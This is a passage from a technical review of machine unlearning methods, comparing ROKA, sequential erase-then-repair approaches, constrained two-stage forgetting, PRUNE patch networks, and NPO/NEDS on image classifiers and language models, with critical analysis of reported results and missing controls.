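*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RMU had a much larger effect, lowering Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions in WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.3%. The model and the forgotten material were different, so the results can't be used to rank the two methods, but they are an example of successful removal.

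The learning rate may have been too low to cause much forgetting. Shin and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$, which they considered suitable for relatively small models. The algorithm may also be a poor fit for the task. It needs a target label that is one of the model's possible answers, such as "horse". An exam subject such as anatomy is not one of those answers, because the model chooses among four options in every subject. These runs are not evidence that ROKA protects language models during forgetting, because so little forgetting took place.

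### Where the predictions go

For CIFAR-10, Shin and colleagues counted how often the model predicted each class before and after each removal. This comparison covers all ten classes and is the paper's only numerical comparison with gradient ascent. When a model can no longer answer "ship", the predictions that used to be "ship" must go to other classes. Each class starts with roughly 10% of the predictions, so a rise of up to about 10 points in another class is normal. A larger rise means the model has also started to mislabel pictures of retained classes.

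The table lists the class that gained most after each of several removals, and its gain in percentage points. The last row gives averages over all ten removals.

| Class removed | Gradient ascent | Targeted ROKA | Non-targeted ROKA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ship | airplane, 49.55 | airplane, 8.17 | automobile, 49.08 |
| Truck | automobile, 41.88 | automobile, 22.25 | automobile, 15.42 |
| Horse | deer, 23.20 | deer, 9.02 | automobile, 26.92 |
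| Deer | horse, 17.93 | horse, 6.82 | horse, 21.90 |
| Bird | automobile, 11.61 | frog, 6.19 | frog, 20.33 |
| Average largest gain | 18.8 | 7.5 | 16.8 |

After gradient ascent made the model forget ships, it labelled 58% of all pictures as airplanes. Airplanes and ships each make up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at least 38% of all pictures were labelled as airplanes but showed something else, such as a bird or a truck. After targeted ROKA, the model labelled 17% of pictures as airplanes, and most of these probably showed airplanes or ships.

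This is the strongest result in favour of targeted ROKA. All three methods almost eliminated predictions of the removed class, so forgetting was nearly matched, though not exactly, because gradient ascent can keep damaging a model after its accuracy on the target reaches zero. Even targeted ROKA did not fully solve the problem. When it removed trucks, automobiles gained 22 points, about twice the share that trucks had held.

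The non-targeted version hardly improved on gradient ascent. Shin and colleagues count a class as seriously affected when the change reaches 25 points. By that standard, gradient ascent and non-targeted ROKA each produced two serious shifts, while targeted ROKA produced none. After non-targeted ROKA removed ships, the model labelled 59% of all pictures as automobiles. The model may have reinforced its own mistaken answers, which would be a harmful form of over-healing. *Words Matter* (Mishra, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in training that rewards CLIP for certainty, since the model can meet that objective by giving every image the same label. But gradient ascent produced an equally large shift without any self-labelling, so the forget term alone may be the cause.

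The table also contains errors. Every prediction that leaves one class must go to another, so the changes after each removal should add up to zero. When targeted ROKA removes automobiles, they add up to −9.2. The missing predictions probably went to trucks, which reportedly gained only 0.97 points, compared with 10.36 under gradient ascent and 9.69 under non-targeted ROKA. Correcting this would raise the average for targeted ROKA from 7.5 to 8.4, still less than half the figure for gradient ascent. The changes for ships add up to −2.0, which is too small to alter the comparison.

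Prediction counts measure damage only indirectly. If the model mistook 100 cats for dogs and 100 dogs for cats, both counts would stay the same. Accuracy on each class after ROKA would have measured the damage directly.

### Did healing strengthen the retained classes?

Several features of the results suggest that the 26-point rise for CLIP-base on CIFAR-100 has a different explanation from the one Shin and colleagues give. They say the rise "proves" that healing transfers the contribution of the forgotten knowledge to the retained classes.

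Removing a class eliminates one possible wrong answer. This helped the retrained classifier of Gao and colleagues, which lost three of its ten classes. But with 100 classes, each attracts only about 1% of predictions on average, so correctly redirecting all of a removed class's predictions would add about one percentage point to accuracy.

The rise is also too broad to come from a few close neighbours. A class that starts at 55% can gain at most 45 points, so raising the average of the 99 retained classes by 26 points would require at least 57 such classes to reach perfect accuracy. That looks like a general improvement on CIFAR-100 pictures rather than reinforcement of the target's neighbours. Separate scores for adjacent and remote classes could settle this, but Shin and colleagues report only the average.

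One would expect training CLIP on CIFAR-100 to improve its accuracy generally. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, and the small, blurry photographs in CIFAR-100 are unlike most of those pictures. In targeted ROKA, the healing term trains CLIP on many of these photographs without labels. This would also explain why accuracy rose only in the targeted tests on CLIP, since DeiT-tiny and ViT-base already fitted their datasets and the non-targeted version trains only on the forget set.

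*LaFTer* (2023) reports how much CLIP gains from unlabelled pictures when it does not have to forget anything. Its method has a language model write descriptions of each class and trains a small classifier on those texts. The classifier then labels the pictures, and CLIP trains on distorted copies of them. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.2% to 74.6% with the same type of CLIP model as ROKA's smaller one, and from 75.8% to 87.2% with the larger type, which is higher than the 84.3% that ROKA reached.

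ROKA has no such classifier and relies on CLIP's own answers. One test in *LaFTer* comes closer to that situation. When CLIP's own matching scores supplied the labels, the smaller model reached only 67.4%, a gain of 3.2 points.

Other methods give results in the same range. *CLIPTTA* (2025) reports 72.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for TENT, which trains CLIP to be more certain about unlabelled pictures, and 2.4 points more for its own method. Both results use a model that needs more compute than one of ROKA's two models and less than the other. The self-training method in *Masked Unsupervised Self-training for Label-free Image Classification* (Li, Savarese and Hoi, 2022) raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by 9.4 points to 77.7%.

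Training without labels can also make CLIP worse. In *LaFTer*'s comparisons, one earlier method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by a point, and two lowered it on ImageNet. ROKA's loss on Tiny-ImageNet with CLIP-base may have a similar cause. That was the only case where CLIP's initial answers were wrong more often than right, so more than half of the self-generated labels may have been wrong.

Extra training on unlabelled pictures could therefore plausibly explain at least part of the gain, but it does not easily explain all of it. ROKA's 80.6% with CLIP-base is six points above the best result in *LaFTer* for the same type of model, and its 26-point rise is more than twice the largest CIFAR-100 gain described here.

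Part of the difference comes from the models' starting scores. Before unlearning, ROKA's CLIP-base scores 54.7%, while *LaFTer* reports 64.2% and *microCLIP* (2025) reports 64.5%. ROKA's starting score for CLIP-large is also about ten points lower than the one in *LaFTer*. The wording of the class names might be responsible. In *LaFTer*, a classifier trained only on text scored 59.0% on CIFAR-100 with class names alone, and 65.4% when the text also included descriptions and phrases such as "a photo of a". If ROKA's tests began with poorly worded prompts, some of the later gain could be recovery from a low starting score.

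The top six points are still hard to explain, because ROKA's training seems to have been much lighter. *LaFTer* used 50 passes over the pictures and a learning rate 200 times higher, although it adjusted less than 0.4% of the model's weights. ROKA may be an unusually efficient way to train CLIP, or something in the evaluation may have changed between the two measurements, but the published results do not show which.

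A control run of targeted ROKA without $L_{\text{forget}}$, using the same batches, siblings and value of $\alpha$, would separate the effects of forgetting from those of extra training. If accuracy on the retained classes still rose to about 80%, forgetting would have contributed nothing to the improvement. If it rose much less, that would be some evidence that removing one class strengthens others. Shin and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not compare ROKA with fine-tuning removal, which might have raised CLIP's accuracy even more.

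The zeros in the target column need a similar check. *Erase or Hide?* reports that widely used unlearning methods often only hide knowledge in language models, and much of it returns with further training. Without a relearning test, ROKA's results show that CLIP stopped naming the removed classes, but not that it can no longer recognise them.

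## Repairing after forgetting, under a constraint

ROKA is designed to repair the target's neighbours in the same training step that damages them. The alternative is to erase the target first and repair the damage afterwards. The repair then has a clear error to correct, but nothing in ordinary repair training keeps the target forgotten. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* therefore restricts the repair to changes that should leave the forgetting intact.

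### Joint, alternating and sequential training

A joint loss, as in ROKA, combines forgetting and repair in every update. The two effects largely cancel each other out when a forget example closely resembles a retained one.

Alternating training makes a pass over the forget set, then one over the retain set, and repeats. Damage never builds up for long, but each repair pass may bring back some of what the previous pass removed. Sequential training does all the erasing first and all the repair second. The erasing can then be crude, for example by resetting some weights to random values, because the model doesn't have to work well until the end.

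A joint loss also leaves open which retained example goes into the same update as which forget example. Bushipaka and colleagues tested three ways of pairing their 98 questions about little-known people with 1,801 retained questions:

- One-to-one pairing draws 98 random retained questions for each pass.
- Cyclic pairing uses all 1,801 and repeats the forget questions to match, whether or not the two are related.
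- Modular pairing also uses all 1,801, but pairs each person's forget questions with questions about that person's neighbours. The 293 general-knowledge questions have no such person, so they get random partners.

The table gives scores for forgetting and retained knowledge, and higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on retained knowledge. DPO, the method NPO derives from, trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer.

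| Removal method | One-to-one | Cyclic | Modular |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
| DPO with retain term | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

One-to-one pairing does very badly here, probably mostly because it had so few updates. Over four passes it used only 392 pairs, compared with 7,204 for the other two methods. When Bushipaka and colleagues extended it to 100 passes with DPO, it used 9,800 pairs and came close to the other two.

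Cyclic and modular pairing use the same number of pairs, so comparing them is fairer. Modular pairing was clearly better with DPO. With gradient ascent, it preserved more but also forgot less, which could just be a different point on the same trade-off. With NPO, the difference was negligible. A clear improvement with only one of the three methods, without error ranges, is weak evidence for matching neighbours within each update.

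Repetition seems to matter most for facts the model knows well. The model had memorised answers about the writers Ted Kooser and Ann Brashares unusually firmly. For these two, forgetting stayed below 0.10 under one-to-one pairing but rose above 0.50 under both longer schedules. Bushipaka and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from repeating the forget questions, but they say they cannot explain it.

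### What the NeurIPS competition entries had in common

The best evidence that sequential repair is practical comes from a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which 1,121 teams took part. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) analysed seven of the top eight entries and found that most first erased the target data's influence and then repaired the model.

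The model estimated people's age group from photographs of their faces. Teams had to remove about 2% of the training photographs, including every photograph of each person who had asked for deletion. The goal was to match a retrained model. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. The eight-hour limit left less than a minute for each run.

For every deleted photograph, the organisers looked at how much confidence the models gave to the right answer, and searched for thresholds that separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. The harder it was to separate them, the higher the forgetting score $F$. They then adjusted this score for accuracy:

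$$F\times\frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}}\times\frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

An entry with $F=0.8$ that kept 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets would score 0.72, so poor repair lowers the score even when forgetting is good.

Five of the entries show how much the two phases varied:

| Entry | How it erased | How it repaired |
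|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Pushed predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities, then contrasted them with predictions on retained photographs | True labels, after each of the eight contrast passes |
| Kookmin | Reset the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients | True labels, with smaller updates for the weights it had not reset |
| Seif | Added random noise to the convolutional weights | True labels, with a little more noise before the last pass |
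| Sebastian | Reset the 99% of weights closest to zero | True labels, while keeping the model about as certain as the original |
| Amnesiacs | Reset the first and last layers | Original outputs on held-out photographs, then true labels and original outputs on retained ones |

The orders are not sharply separated, since most of Fanchuan's training alternated between forget and retain passes. Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that the phases overlap in function, because fine-tuning on retained data makes the model forget a little of the forget set.

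Sebastian had the best forgetting score but the largest penalty for lost accuracy, which is unsurprising because it reset nearly every weight. Kookmin and Seif ended with high accuracy on the retained training photographs but lower accuracy on unseen ones. Repair apparently restored their answers on familiar photographs better than their general ability to judge age. Plain fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score and still classified 93.6% of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 85.6% for retraining.

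Several entries beat older methods that combine ascent and retention, including SCRUB, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retained data close to the original model's. The sequential order may not be the reason, because the teams developed their entries against the competition's own score. The organisers tried to offset this advantage by tuning the older methods on the same score.

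The advantage also shrank on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, where random labelling followed by repair beat some of the top entries with light retuning. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan on this dataset in a limited search. They scored the retained photographs only as a whole, so the competition shows little about damage to the target's neighbours.

### Forgetting while the remote data stay fixed

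*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* separates adjacent from remote data and gives each a different role. In its main test, a classifier sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups of five classes each. The classifier must stop labelling aquarium fish as "fish" while still applying that label to the other four classes in the group, such as sharks and trout.

The first stage raises the forget loss as far as possible while holding the remote loss at its original value:

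$$\min_\theta\; -L_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{rem}}(\theta)=L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_0)$$

An augmented Lagrangian turns this constraint into part of the loss. If $\Delta=L_{\text{rem}}(\theta)-L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_0)$ is the amount by which the remote loss has drifted, each update lowers

$$-L_f(\theta)+\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2$$

and then adds $\mu\Delta$ to $\lambda$, which starts at zero. The gradient of the last two terms is $(\lambda+\mu\Delta)\nabla L_{\text{rem}}$, so this is the usual retain term with a weight that adjusts itself.

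Suppose $\mu=10$, as in the experiments, and the remote loss is 0.02 too high. The weight on the remote data is then 0.2. If the gap is still 0.02 at the next update, the weight rises to 0.4, then to 0.6, and so on until it is large enough to close the gap. If the remote loss drops below its starting value, the weight falls again. An engineer still has to choose $\mu$, but values of 5, 10 and 20 gave almost the same results. The researchers also cap the forget loss of each photograph at 10, so that training can't increase the loss on a few photographs without limit.

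The first stage does nothing to protect the other four kinds of fish. Accuracy on unseen photographs of them falls from 80.00% to zero, presumably because the model has stopped answering "fish" at all. The second stage brings it back to 78.17%. Because accuracy was measured before, between and after the two stages, this is clear evidence that a repair can restore lost accuracy rather than only prevent the loss.

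The researchers also tried protecting all the retained data from the start, which amounts to a joint method. The results, in percent, were:

| Version | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage, remote data protected | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.73 |
| First stage, all retained data protected | 5.00 | 72.75 | 84.08 |
| Both stages | 2.33 | 78.17 | 81.10 |

(The row labels in the researchers' table are the reverse of their text, but only the text makes sense, since protecting the other fish would hardly destroy accuracy on them.) Letting accuracy on the neighbouring classes collapse and then repairing it left it about five points higher than protecting those classes throughout. Forgetting was also slightly better, but accuracy on the remote classes was three points lower. The joint training may have been shorter, because the researchers do not say whether they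 extended it to match the two stages combined. This is still the closest thing to a direct test of order, and the result modestly favours erasing first.

### Repairing only in permitted directions

The second stage trains on the adjacent data. Ordinary training would follow the gradient $g=\nabla L_{\text{adj}}$, but the other fish look so much like aquarium fish that this would soon teach the model to recognise both. Projected gradient descent first removes the part of $g$ that would change the forget loss or the remote loss:

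$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(g-\text{Proj}_V\,g\right),\qquad V=\text{span}\{\nabla L_f,\nabla L_{\text{rem}}\}$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the repair has only the forget loss to protect. If $g=(3,4)$ and the forget gradient points along $(1,0)$, the projection removes the 3 and the update follows $(0,4)$. The forget loss stays the same for a small enough step. The adjacent loss falls by $16\eta$, compared with $25\eta$ without the projection, so the repair is 64% as fast.

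If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the repair keeps a share $1-c^2$, which is 19% at a cosine of 0.9. The method therefore repairs most slowly where the neighbours are most entangled with the target, and it can't repair at all if the gradients line up exactly.

The researchers prove that each update changes the two protected losses only by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, while the adjacent loss falls in proportion to $\eta$. This guarantee covers a single small step, but errors can add up over many steps, and real training estimates the gradients from batches of examples. Accuracy on the remote classes, which the projection was meant to protect, fell from 84.73% to 81.10% during the second stage.

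### Why plain projection fails

A more serious fault of plain projection is that, in the researchers' experiment, accuracy on the forget set climbed steadily during the repair even though the average loss on it stayed about the same. This is possible because accuracy depends on how many examples have a low loss, and that number can vary widely for the same average.

This example uses four photographs of aquarium fish with invented losses. With 20 possible answers, the model's top answer has a probability of at least 1/20. Any photograph it classifies correctly therefore has a loss of at most $\log 20\approx3.0$, and any photograph with a higher loss is misclassified.

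| Photograph | After the first stage | After plain projection | With the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| C | 6.0 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| D | 7.0 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Average loss | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Photographs A and B look most like the fish that the model is relearning, so their losses fall along with those of the neighbours. Plain projection only has to keep the average loss on the forget set steady, which it can do by raising the losses on C and D even further. The model now gives "fish" a probability of 82% for A and 67% for B, so it recognises half of the forget set again.

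The remedy is to hold the whole spread of losses in place. The Wasserstein-2 distance compares two sets of losses after sorting each from lowest to highest:

$$W_2=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the $i$-th lowest losses now and at the end of the first stage. In the example, $W_2^2$ is 27.1 after plain projection and 0.025 with the penalty. Because the formula sorts the losses first, two photographs can swap places at no cost, which does no harm to the overall accuracy.

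The second stage then projects away the gradient of a new forget loss in place of the old one:

$$\tilde L_f=(1-\alpha)L_f+\alpha W_2^2$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ in the main experiments. The effect shows up if the repair tries to widen the gap in the plain-projection column, lowering the loss of A by another 0.1 and raising that of D by 0.1. The average stays the same, so plain projection allows it. In $\tilde L_f$ the two changes no longer cancel. They add about 0.11 and 0.14, and the projection removes the part of the step that causes this increase. At the very start of the repair $W_2$ is zero and so is its gradient, which means the penalty only begins to work once the losses have started to spread.

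There is also a bound on how much accuracy can return. If every forget example has a loss of at least $m>\log n$ after the first stage, where $n$ is the number of possible answers, and $\tilde L_f$ then changes by less than $\varepsilon$, accuracy on the forget set is at most

$$\left(\frac{B}{m-\log n}\right)^2,\qquad B=\frac{1}{\alpha}-1+\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$$

With $n=20$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 4% if every loss is at least 10, but 52% if the lowest loss is 5. The guarantee is therefore useful only after very thorough forgetting, and it covers only the deleted examples, not new pictures of the same thing.

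### Results on four datasets

The researchers repeated the test on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model had to forget dogs but keep other mammals, and on two datasets with people in them. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen examples, in the order forget/adjacent/remote.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ToxiGen | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 90.00/80.00/85.33 | 89.38/94.95/93.33 | 78.06/95.48/85.63 | 81.37/89.93/90.82 |
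| Gradient ascent | 56.00/59.00/80.57 | 1.56/16.57/75.85 | 43.78/66.64/76.38 | 0.00/0.00/91.16 |
| Fine-tuning removal | 62.33/77.83/83.89 | 88.33/93.65/89.19 | 47.73/92.37/84.73 | 67.56/88.71/89.77 |
| SCRUB | 7.00/54.75/75.42 | 7.22/81.97/88.29 | 57.67/90.65/80.00 | 71.10/89.22/90.57 |
| Two-stage method | 2.33/78.17/81.10 | 3.11/91.27/88.88 | 14.29/85.86/85.23 | 25.48/75.05/92.38 |

On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the other fish by 21 points, yet the model still recognised most aquarium fish. Fine-tuning preserved accuracy on the other fish but forgot even less. The fairest comparison is with the methods that also brought the forget score below 10%, whose accuracy on the other fish ranged from 2.83% to 54.75%, far below the two-stage method's 78.17%. The two-stage method took 14.2 minutes, compared with 12.4 for fine-tuning and 70.1 for retraining.

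However, the advantage depends on the network. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-100 test with a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, SCRUB scored 3.00/89.58/94.69 and the two-stage method scored 0.67/89.50/93.22. The two methods nearly tied, even though SCRUB has no second stage, projection or penalty.

ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless sentences about different groups of people. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier with every sentence about LGBTQ people labelled as harmless, then tried to make it forget the toxic ones. Because the classifier has only two possible answers, forgetting a wrong one means switching to the right one. The two-stage method corrected most of the errors, but it also raised the share of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people flagged as toxic from 4.5% to 14.1%. GDR, which adjusts the forget and retain gradients to reduce conflicts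 between them, came fairly close with 19.83/83.92/85.52.

CelebA was the hardest test. The classifier sorts photographs of celebrities into four classes by gender and whether they are smiling. The forget set contains women from one class who are neither young nor wearing glasses, and the adjacent photographs are the rest of that class. Even after the repair, accuracy on the adjacent photographs was 75.05%, down from 89.93%. The forgetting also generalised poorly, since the model correctly classified 1.85% of the deleted photographs but 25.48% of similar unseen ones.

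Remote accuracy on CelebA rose from 90.82% to 92.38%, but this isn't evidence that the repair strengthened anything. Gradient ascent also raised it, to 91.16%, and DELETE, another unlearning method, raised it to 93.97% while completely destroying accuracy on the adjacent photographs. As in the class removals described earlier, accuracy can rise because a model that gives one answer less often also gives that answer wrongly less often.

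### What the penalty costs

The penalty helps keep the target forgotten but lowers accuracy on its neighbours. On CIFAR-100, leaving it out raised accuracy on the other fish from 78.17% to 87.00%, but the researchers report that forget accuracy also rose, by 14.33 points on unseen photographs and 18.87 on the deleted ones. The test set contains 400 photographs of the other fish and 100 of aquarium fish, the target, so without the penalty the model correctly classified about 35 more photographs of the other fish and about 14 more of the target.

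The penalty suits the researchers' goal, which is to get forget accuracy as low as possible, not to match retraining. But a model retrained without aquarium fish still called 38.40% of them fish, and scored 83.92% on unseen photographs of the other kinds. The version without the penalty is closer to both figures, so anyone trying to match the retrained model would probably do better to leave the penalty out, or at least weaken it.

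The full method also looks worse when compared with the retrained model instead of the original. Its accuracy on the other fish is 1.8 points below the original model's and 5.8 points below the retrained model's, although the retrained model's accuracy varied by several points between runs. On ToxiGen, retraining did better than the two-stage method even by the researchers' own standard. On the training sentences, retraining left 8.58% of the bad labels in place, compared with 11.95% for the two-stage method, and kept 93.71% accuracy on the adjacent sentences, compared with 88.88%.

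The second stage trains directly on photographs whose right answer is always "fish", so the model can improve on them just by giving that answer more readily. This would also make it label some of the aquarium fish correctly again, and it is a simpler explanation than strengthening for why the 87.00% exceeds the scores of both the original model and the retrained one. A test with bees as the target and other insects as neighbours showed the same pattern. Without the penalty, the model scored 16.33% on bees and 86.67% on the other insects, compared with 6.33% and 80.92% with the penalty. A control without forgetting would help to settle the question, but the researchers did not run one.

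Someone also has to decide which data are adjacent, though the method tolerates mistakes. Moving a random 20% of the other fish into the remote set gave 5.00/77.32/80.08, and moving 20% of the remote photographs into the adjacent set gave 5.33/81.37/78.92. The researchers also tried a rule that automatically finds the 20 retained photographs nearest to each aquarium fish and treats the ones that come up most often as adjacent. They describe the results as comparable to those from the dataset's own groups.

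### What PRUNE certifies

The two-stage method's guarantees hold only for small steps, or under conditions that training may not meet. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim for firmer guarantees by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small patch network that changes the answers on chosen examples. They borrow the idea from "neural network repair", which fixes wrong answers in a trained model. PRUNE instead makes right answers wrong, and it protects other knowledge by keeping the change local. It does not repair the model in the sense of restoring or strengthening knowledge.

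PRUNE works on classifiers whose final layers use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such layers divide their input space into regions, and within each region they compute a simple linear function. To forget one example, PRUNE proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the region that contains the example.
2. It picks a wrong answer at random and computes the smallest linear change $m(x)$ that produces this answer throughout the region.
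3. It builds a switch $n(x)$ that equals one inside the region and drops to zero outside it.
4. It combines the two into a patch and adds the patch's output to that of the final layers.

The patch is

$$\text{ReLU}(m+Hn-H)-\text{ReLU}(-m+Hn-H)$$

where $H$ is the largest size that $m$ reaches in the region. Inside, $n=1$ and the formula reduces to $m$. Outside, $n=0$, and both terms vanish as long as $m$ is no larger than $H$. With $m=3$ and $H=5$, for example, the patch adds 3 inside the region and nothing outside. Li and colleagues define $H$ only from values inside the region, so the patch could still leak if $m$ grows larger elsewhere.

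Their first theorem states that a patch can change the model's answer on one forgotten example without changing its answer on any other training example. This presumably requires that no other training example falls in the same region. The second theorem covers larger forget sets, but it guarantees only that the answers change on at least a chosen share of the set, such as 90%. It gives no guarantee for the remaining data.

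To save time, PRUNE groups the forget set into clusters and uses one linear change for many regions. On CIFAR-10, forgetting 100 photographs lowered accuracy on unseen ones by 1.04 points. Forgetting 500 lowered it by 3.98 points, and lowered accuracy on the retained training photographs by 5.63 points.

Neither theorem guarantees that the patched model resembles a retrained one, and it usually won't. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, retraining a model without a few hundred examples barely changed its answers on them. They regard this as a flaw in the usual standard, since it gives people no visible sign that a company has deleted their data. An outside auditor can easily check for a wrong answer, but a wrong answer shows only that the output has changed. As with ULD, the original weights remain, so removing the patch restores the old model.

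Li and colleagues also used PRUNE to remove whole classes, with a wider switch meant to catch unseen examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero for training photographs and 9.02% for unseen ones. Accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 97.72% to 91.14% for training photographs and from 87.95% to 82.99% for unseen ones. Li and colleagues did not score adjacent and remote classes separately, so it is unclear whether most of that loss was in classes adjacent to the target.

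## Comparing repair with plain removal in language models

In the image-classifier experiments, researchers could compare each repair with a retrained model. They rarely have a retrained version of a large language model, so they mostly compare a repair with other ways of removing the same knowledge. The result depends heavily on which comparisons they run.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison first requires that the methods forget the same amount of the target, because a method that hardly removes anything also does little damage, as ROKA's Llama runs showed. If one method keeps 75% of related knowledge with 10% of the target left, and another keeps 70% with 2% left, the scores don't show which is better. The usual solution is to run each method at several strengths and compare the runs that forgot equal amounts. This is unnecessary only when one method both forgets more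 of the target and retains more related knowledge.

The methods also need the same amount of retained data, the same number of updates and an equally thorough search for good settings. Adjacent and remote knowledge need separate scores, preferably on questions that the repair did not rehearse. Five runs are then enough to separate the possible causes of a good result:

| Run | Question it answers |
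|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | How much damage does unprotected removal do? |
| Fine-tuning alone, on random retained data | Does the target fade without any ascent? |
| Gradient ascent with random retained data | How much damage does ordinary rehearsal prevent? |
| Gradient ascent with neighbours | Does rehearsing related knowledge prevent more? |
| Neighbour training without forgetting | How far would the same extra training have raised the scores by itself? |

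Suppose a model scores 80% on adjacent knowledge before unlearning. Gradient ascent alone lowers the score to 50%, adding random retained data gives 65%, and adding neighbours instead gives 83%. Using neighbours rather than random data therefore adds 18 points. The final score is above the original, but if training on neighbours without forgetting gives 90%, the removal itself lowered the score by seven points, and the gain over the original came from the neighbour training.

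No study described here includes all five runs. The memory-graph experiment with MAGE compared neighbours with Wikipedia text and found a gain of less than two points. KARU's test of neighbourhood sampling kept the amount of forgetting nearly equal across runs. Neither included a run that trained on the neighbours without also forgetting the target.

### Negative preference optimisation

Several of the studies replace gradient ascent with negative preference optimisation (NPO), whose updates weaken as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Let $p$ be the probability that the model now gives to a word in the forget set, and $p_0$ its probability before unlearning. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, write the loss for one word as

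$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how soon the pressure fades. The derivative with respect to $\log p$ is

$$\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad r=\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

The same derivative is always one for gradient ascent. NPO's derivative also starts at one, because $r=1$ when $p=p_0$. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 0.18 once the word is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once the word is a hundredth as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, it is still 0.77 when the word is a hundredth as likely, so NPO with a small $\beta$ behaves much like gradient ascent for a long time.

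Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits damage by weakening its updates as the model forgets the target, but it does not identify which other facts need protection. A retain term must still specify those facts.

### Confining the update with linked facts

The method in *GONE*, called NEDS, adds linked facts to NPO. It represents each fact as a triple, such as Einstein, won, Nobel Prize, and looks up the surrounding facts in a knowledge graph. From these it takes the ten that are most similar in meaning to the target and turns them into questions. It then minimises

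$$L_{\text{NPO}}+\lambda\sum_n w_n\left[-\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\right]$$

where $x_n$ is a neighbour question, $y_n$ its true answer and $w_n$ its weight. The idea is to confine the update to the target by penalising any harm to nearby facts. The researchers describe the second term as keeping the neighbours' probabilities where they were. In fact, it rewards any increase in the probability of the right answer, so it could also strengthen neighbours that the model knew poorly.

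The argument for including neighbours uses a short proof that if training moves the model's internal representation of one question, it must also move the representations of sufficiently close questions. This holds for any small training step, whether or not the goal is unlearning, and it does not show that ten neighbours are enough to prevent the damage.

The benchmark, also called GONE, tests whether the model can still infer a forgotten fact. Training uses only direct questions, such as who directed a certain film. The test adds paraphrases, reversed questions that give the answer and ask for the subject, and questions that need two or three linked facts, such as what country the film's director comes from.

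The researchers measure retained knowledge on other facts about the same subject, which might include Einstein's country of birth if the target is his Nobel Prize. They keep only facts whose answers are more than three links away from the forgotten answer, so that the model can't use them to work that answer out. The score excludes the neighbours used in training and does not distinguish adjacent from remote knowledge.

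The table gives results for Wikidata facts posed as ordinary questions. All scores run from zero to one, and higher is better. The first three columns show how little remains of the forgotten answers.

| Model and method | Direct | Reversed | Multi-step | Retained facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
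| Gradient descent | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.908 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Gradient descent | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.643 | 0.608 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NEDS removed far more than NPO but also kept less, so the comparison does not show which is better at limiting damage. On Mistral, both methods removed nearly everything that direct questions could reveal, and NEDS kept 12 points more on a 100-point scale. This is the study's best evidence that neighbours reduce over-forgetting, but NEDS also used a fifth of NPO's learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

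On Mistral, gradient ascent retained almost as much knowledge as NEDS (0.834 against 0.839) at nearly the same level of direct forgetting. The gap was larger on fill-in-the-blank questions (0.714 against 0.770). The clearer difference was that the model could still infer more of the answers to reversed and multi-step questions after gradient ascent. NPO did much better than NEDS on reversed questions (0.730 against 0.562) and equally well on multi-step ones, so the forget loss may matter more here than the neighbours.

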